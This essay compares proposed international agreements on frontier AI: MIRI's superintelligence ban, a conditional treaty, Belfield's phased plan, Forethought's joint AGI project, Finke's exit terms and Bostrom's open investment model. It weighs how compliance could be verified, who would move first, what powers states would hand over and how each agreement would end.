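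### Secrets, better algorithms and hidden sites

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors would learn more than they needed to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report by Harack and colleagues, says that an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. For example, a machine in a data centre that both sides trust might examine a training run and report only whether it had stayed within the agreed limit. Most of the methods that protect secrets best still need research. Human inspectors are available now, but they can remember what they see. Governments could start by inspecting chip factories and wait for better tools before inspecting inside AI companies.

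Better algorithms would weaken any limit based on compute. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it will take 10,000 in a little over three years, which is about the size at which satellites can no longer reliably find a site. States could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten find that lowering the limit affects the search for hidden sites much more than the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites, because inspectors can keep following each registered chip however low the limit goes. They also raise the possibility of restricting some AI research to slow the decline, though a ban on research would be much harder to verify than a ban on building data centres.

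The most serious of these objections is that a state could hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state made a determined effort to do so, inspectors couldn't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. A state that cheats will also choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of breaches at declared data centres but only 30% at hidden ones, their chance of catching a well-informed cheat is closer to 30%, and better monitoring of the declared sites would barely raise it.

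States can best check on each other by using several methods that don't share weaknesses. If satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeded. The chances won't be fully independent, since a government that is good at hiding buildings may also be good at silencing its staff. But tracking new chips would help all three methods, because a hidden site that couldn't get any would have to rely on an ageing stock.

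A treaty can also set consequences for keeping inspectors out. Under nuclear agreements, other states may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an AI agreement could make refusal a breach in itself. If a state then kept inspectors out of a building, the others could stop handing over control without proof of what was inside.

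## What staged agreements on AI have been proposed, and how well would they work?

Researchers have drafted several plans for sharing control of frontier AI. Some would have states limit AI development together, while others would have them build the most advanced systems together and divide the votes. Each plan has to settle who acts first, what triggers the next step, which powers states hand over, what the United States and China each gain, and how the arrangement ends. Five of the fullest plans are:

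- **A ban on superintelligence.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It would ban large training runs, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.
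- **A conditional treaty.** In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues proposed that a network of government safety institutes should be able to pause AI development when they find the risk unacceptable.
- **A phased plan.** Belfield combines an international AI agency and an agreement on chips with a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies.
- **A joint project.** Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, in which the United States would have 52% of the votes.
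- **An exit plan.** Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should relax a limit on training runs, and recommends that the agreement expire after five years unless they renew it.

MIRI's ban and the conditional treaty both make restraint conditional, but they place the burden of proof differently. The ban would keep large training runs illegal until there is good evidence that they would be safe, while the treaty would let developers continue until the institutes find too much danger. Forethought's joint project would share ownership of the technology, with the leading state keeping a majority.

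### From one step to the next

MIRI describes six stages that could lead from today's diplomacy to superintelligence.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips |
| 2. Transparency | Open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on important AI systems every year, and give notice of large training runs |
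| 3. Negotiation | Negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are used |
| 4. Full agreement | Bring the limits and inspections into force |
| 5. Preparation | Work with other countries on safety research and on problems such as misuse and concentrated power |
| 6. Superintelligence | Apply the solutions and develop superintelligence safely |

The two countries would take the main steps together, so neither would have to go first. MIRI calls the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and names no event that would move the countries from one stage to the next. It expects governments to take more demanding steps as political will grows. The two countries' new incident channel resembles an item in stage two, but they announced it without the stage-one promise about cyberattacks.

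The biggest jump is from stage three to stage four, when each country goes from mostly sharing information to needing the other's permission for much of its AI development. The first three stages would also require so little of a hostile state that its compliance wouldn't reveal its intentions.

Stage four has a much more exact timetable. On the first day, governments would begin monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 10,000 H100 chips. They would reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and finish within two years. The largest clusters come first because they could break the limit fastest. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could do so in under three hours, while 100 would need almost four months. However, the plan is vague about what would persuade governments to let anyone look for the chips.

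Belfield proposes starting with domestic regulation and leaving agreements with adversaries until last. A government would first require companies to assess the risks of large training runs, then to improve their security, open their data centres to audits and get approval before releasing a model. Safety institutes in different countries would test models together, and their network would grow into an international agency that monitors safeguards. Allies would pilot a joint project, invest more if it went well and absorb the remaining projects into it.

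Each phase gives governments experience for the next, much as European aviation authorities examined aircraft together before they had a common agency. Belfield also expects the early institutions to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. The American experience so far suggests this pressure may be weak, because President Trump revoked the reporting rules that Belfield took as a starting point.

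The conditional treaty has a clearer trigger. If a model exceeded a compute threshold, auditors would examine it, the developer's security and how the company is run, and the institutes could order a pause. But existing tests of AI models are unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a test can greatly change a model's score, and that Britain's AI institute says tests can't certify a model as safe. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be harmless.

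One possible remedy is a more realistic test, such as a controlled trial of whether untrained people could make a weapon with the model's help. Another is to require developers to prove that their models are safe, which would bring the treaty closer to MIRI's ban. Until the tests improve, institutes in rival countries could read the same result differently, and each might be quicker to see danger in the other country's models.

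### What powers would states hand over?

MIRI's proposed ban would take a great deal of power from states and give most of it to the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council that could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the system daily, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's head could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

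Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal, apart from special exceptions for uses such as medicine. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that many. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. An inspector from either country could therefore stop a university project in the other.

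A limit on compute alone would soon weaken as algorithms improve. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today, which is more than GPT-4 took. MIRI would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms and require larger legal runs to use only approved techniques. It concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It thinks enforcement is possible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

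Forethought instead proposes that a coalition build AGI before anyone else and then go on to superintelligence. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project without its permission. That limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

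The ownership would be divided as follows.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing", meaning those that accept the training limit and don't attack members | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% |

The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

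The two-thirds rule may protect the other members less than it seems, because companies could buy shares but couldn't vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, which is just enough for a two-thirds majority alone. The other founders would then depend on the rule that six of the nine must consent. Forethought includes that rule in its summary of the plan but leaves it out of the draft treaty.

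The plan's physical safeguards may matter more than its voting rules, because an American president could ignore a lost vote much more easily than the shutdown of a data centre. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for them all. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking one would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

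### Would Washington and Beijing want these deals?

MIRI acknowledges that its ban would require the United States to give up its lead. In return, the United States would get protection from its own AI systems and more confidence that China was not racing ahead. MIRI thinks an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This is a good argument to make to a president who fears superintelligence more than he fears China, but it would do little to persuade one who thinks the United States should stay ahead.

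Forethought's plan should appeal to such a president more, because the United States would keep control of most decisions, share the costs and secure its supply of chips and chipmaking machines. The other founders could press the United States to join by threatening to withhold that equipment or to supply China. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely now, but argues that they would become more plausible if governments thought AGI was close, because countries outside the project would risk losing all influence.

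China would benefit from MIRI's ban in some respects. It would have the same veto as the United States, although it has about a seventh as much compute, and the ban would stop the United States from pulling further ahead. But the ban would also stop Chinese companies from training large models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the ban would allow.

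The joint project offers China much less. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would not accept China's inclusion. It also leaves out Taiwan, partly to make China more likely to join. Half of the 10% of shares for countries in good standing would be divided equally and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9% of the shares if every country qualified. It could buy more, but even if it bought all 23% of the shares on sale, it could not block a major decision by itself.

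China would also have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission. In exchange it would get trade in AI products, cheap access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The members would be free to break that promise once they had superintelligence, which is the problem Fearon's gunslingers faced. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. This threat would probably push China to build its own supply chain faster rather than give up its AI industry.

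Belfield's chip agreement would benefit China more immediately by giving it advanced chips. China would have a strong reason to keep its promises while it depends on foreign chips, but it would have less to lose by leaving as it learns to make its own. If the agreement takes decades to build, as Belfield thinks it might, the offer of chips may have lost most of its value by the time China could accept it.

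China's political system creates a further problem for plans that rely on national regulators. A Narrow Path, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years and have independent national agencies enforce it. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and can't easily defy it. Local officials may also protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

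The same problem affects Belfield's plan, which needs an agency to certify each country's regulation, and the conditional treaty if it relies on a Chinese safety institute. It affects MIRI's ban less because American inspectors would be at the data centres. China has accepted international inspectors in part of its civil nuclear industry, where they work alongside agencies that are not independent of the government. A treaty could reasonably require that inspectors be able to check the facts without requiring that the regulator be independent.

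### When would the limits end?

A government may hesitate to accept limits on AI if it doesn't know when they will end. Finke examined eight major agreements, including the main nuclear treaties and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early.

It is hard to write a condition that is both accurate and easy to check. For example, members could agree to relax the limit after three years without a serious AI accident. But a safe record with weak systems would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Tests of safety measures can also mislead. Finke describes a defence against harmful requests that held up fairly well through 3,000 hours of testing. In a later public challenge, several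 people defeated it on all ten test cases within five days.

Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The limits would begin at once, and a new organisation would spend up to five years working out what would make it safe to relax them. The members would have to approve its proposal. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

MIRI's agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests lifting the ban only after methods for making AI follow human intentions have worked for years, there is agreement that they would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. It also mentions a globally monitored project to develop AI carefully, so the ban could eventually lead to something like Forethought's project but with more members.

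How the agreement ends affects who gains from a deadlock. Under MIRI's agreement, China could keep the limit in place by refusing to relax it. Under Finke's, the United States could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Even if both were equally worried about safety, a country that is behind in AI would prefer MIRI's ending and the leader would prefer Finke's. Finke also warns that companies expecting the limits to expire could spend the last years preparing for a burst of development.

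The plans also differ on how a single state could leave. Finke would require four months' notice, mainly so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. MIRI would require twelve months' notice and would make the departing state remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving.

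A longer notice period is safer for the states that stay. Suppose they need six months to restart their own AI projects, and a departing state needs three months after leaving to gain a decisive advantage. Four months' notice would give them seven months to restart, and twelve months' notice would give them fifteen. But a great power that wants to leave because it feels threatened is very unlikely to disable its chips before leaving. MIRI suggests stronger barriers, such as letting each country install kill switches in the other's data centres, but left them out of its draft.

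Under Forethought's plan, members would replace the arrangement by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever came first. Intelsat's similar promise worked partly because both sides expected the American lead to shrink. Talks on replacing Forethought's arrangement, however, could begin after the United States already had AGI. The other members' bargaining power would then depend largely on whether their kill switches still worked.

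### The case against a central body

Critics of pooling fear that a single body could abuse its power. Competing AI companies and governments can check each other to some extent, but perhaps nobody could resist an organisation with a monopoly on superintelligence. Finke points out that a global project could become much more powerful than any one member state, which may make governments reluctant to create it. The concentration of power is also one of Forethought's main doubts about its own plan, which it supports only tentatively.

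Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country would be, because each member would demand protection from the others. That seems right as long as the smaller members have some real power. MIRI answers the charge that its plan would help authoritarians by arguing that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a good reason to worry about private companies, but it is a stronger argument for a ban than for a joint project.

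MIRI's ban would also concentrate power. Other countries could recommend changes to the agreement, but the United States and China could amend it without them. Members could impose sanctions on countries that never joined, and go further if sanctions failed. India or Brazil might see this as two rivals dividing up control of a technology that everyone needs.

A shared project might also have its secrets stolen. It would hold valuable models from several companies in one place, and each additional country would bring more staff and buildings that a spy could exploit. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company below that level probably couldn't keep out a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

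But pooling could also improve security. Governments could give one project better protection than a dozen companies could afford, and five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal already share intelligence with each other. This advantage depends on keeping the group small. Much of the security would be aimed at China, which would make it hard for the project to admit Chinese staff, and the race with China would continue if the project didn't admit them.

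The third objection is that pooling would lock in one country's lead. Forethought partly accepts this, since it tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would speed up AI development.

Forethought would accept that drawback because a project far ahead of its rivals could stop for a few months at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. The argument works only if the lead is large and secure. If China stayed out and raced, the project might bring dangerous systems closer without gaining much freedom to pause. MIRI's ban avoids this problem, but it needs China's agreement from the start.

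### Shares in place of shared control

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a way to spread influence over AI without any state handing powers to another. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of their host country, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger boards than usual, and the host government would promise not to nationalise them, impose special taxes on them or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom calls the idea "basically the status quo", with improvements.

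The model's great advantage is that governments could start using it soon, because company law and stock markets already exist and no state would have to wait for the others. The company and the government could also check each other, since the company could decline to make a product and the government could forbid one.

Bostrom argues that shareholding would spread the benefits and influence more widely than a national project would. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of about 0.9, compared with about 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans had an equal stake and foreigners had none. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to almost 1 when one person has everything.

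The comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom's own example includes ordinary shares with one vote and special shares with 1,000 votes. In a company with a million ordinary shares and 1,100 special ones, the special shareholders would have a majority of the votes with only about 0.1% of the shares. He says his numbers are only illustrative, but founders of technology companies often keep control through special shares.

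The host government's promises have the same weakness as a state's promise to share power later. A president who thought a company was about to build superintelligence would have an enormous incentive to seize the company. Bostrom suggests putting many of the company's data centres abroad to make seizure harder, but President Trump opposes building them there. The United States could also stop a company from selling its best systems to foreign shareholders.

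Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, sorts criticisms of the model into three kinds: it won't work, it won't do enough, and it will have harmful side effects. The second seems the most serious, because shareholders usually want profits and a long pause for safety research would cost a lot of money. Bostrom replies that a company could adopt a legal form that lets its directors put the public interest above profit, and that governments could add international agreements where feasible.

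Bostrom also concedes that shares in American companies would not now persuade rival countries to abandon their projects. The shares might make those countries feel less urgency, and could matter more if everyone came to believe racing was extremely dangerous. His model therefore avoids the problem of who goes first by letting most of the race continue.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who moves first? | What triggers the next step? | What control do states transfer? | What would the US and China gain? | How does it end? |
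|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ban | The US and China together | Growing political will | Approval of all but small training runs | US: safety from its own systems and China's. China: an equal veto | When researchers can make superintelligence safe |
| Conditional treaty | States with safety institutes could start soonest | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | The power to pause development | Both: warning of danger and a check on the other | A pause would presumably end when the risk became acceptable |
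| Belfield's plan | National regulators, then American allies | Experience from the phase before | Certification of regulation and access to chips; ownership among allies | US: leadership of the joint project. China: access to chips | In a lasting system like the one for nuclear energy |
| Forethought's project | A small group of US allies, then the US | A deal with the US, then sales of shares | Ownership of AGI and permission for the largest training runs | US: a majority and shared costs. China: a small stake and access to some models | New terms by 2045 or within five years of AGI |
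| Finke's exit plan | All signatories together | Conditions that the members approve | A limit on training runs | US: an early end date. China: a say in the conditions | After five years, unless members extend it |
| Bostrom's model | Companies and their host government | No fixed trigger | None between states | US: control of regulation. China: possible profits and some votes | When something better replaces it |

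Each plan has a step that needs a much better explanation. MIRI doesn't explain what would lead the United States and China to move from exchanging information to giving each other a veto. For the conditional treaty, the hardest step is getting rival institutes to agree that a risk has become unacceptable. For Belfield's plan, it is moving from an American-led alliance to a deal with the country the alliance was meant to stay ahead of in AI.

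The least explained part of Forethought's proposal is why the United States would accept new terms after it had AGI. Finke leaves open how countries that couldn't agree on safety conditions at the start would agree on them five years later, when at least one of them may prefer to let the limits expire. Bostrom offers no firm way to stop a host government from taking over a company once it becomes powerful enough to be worth taking.
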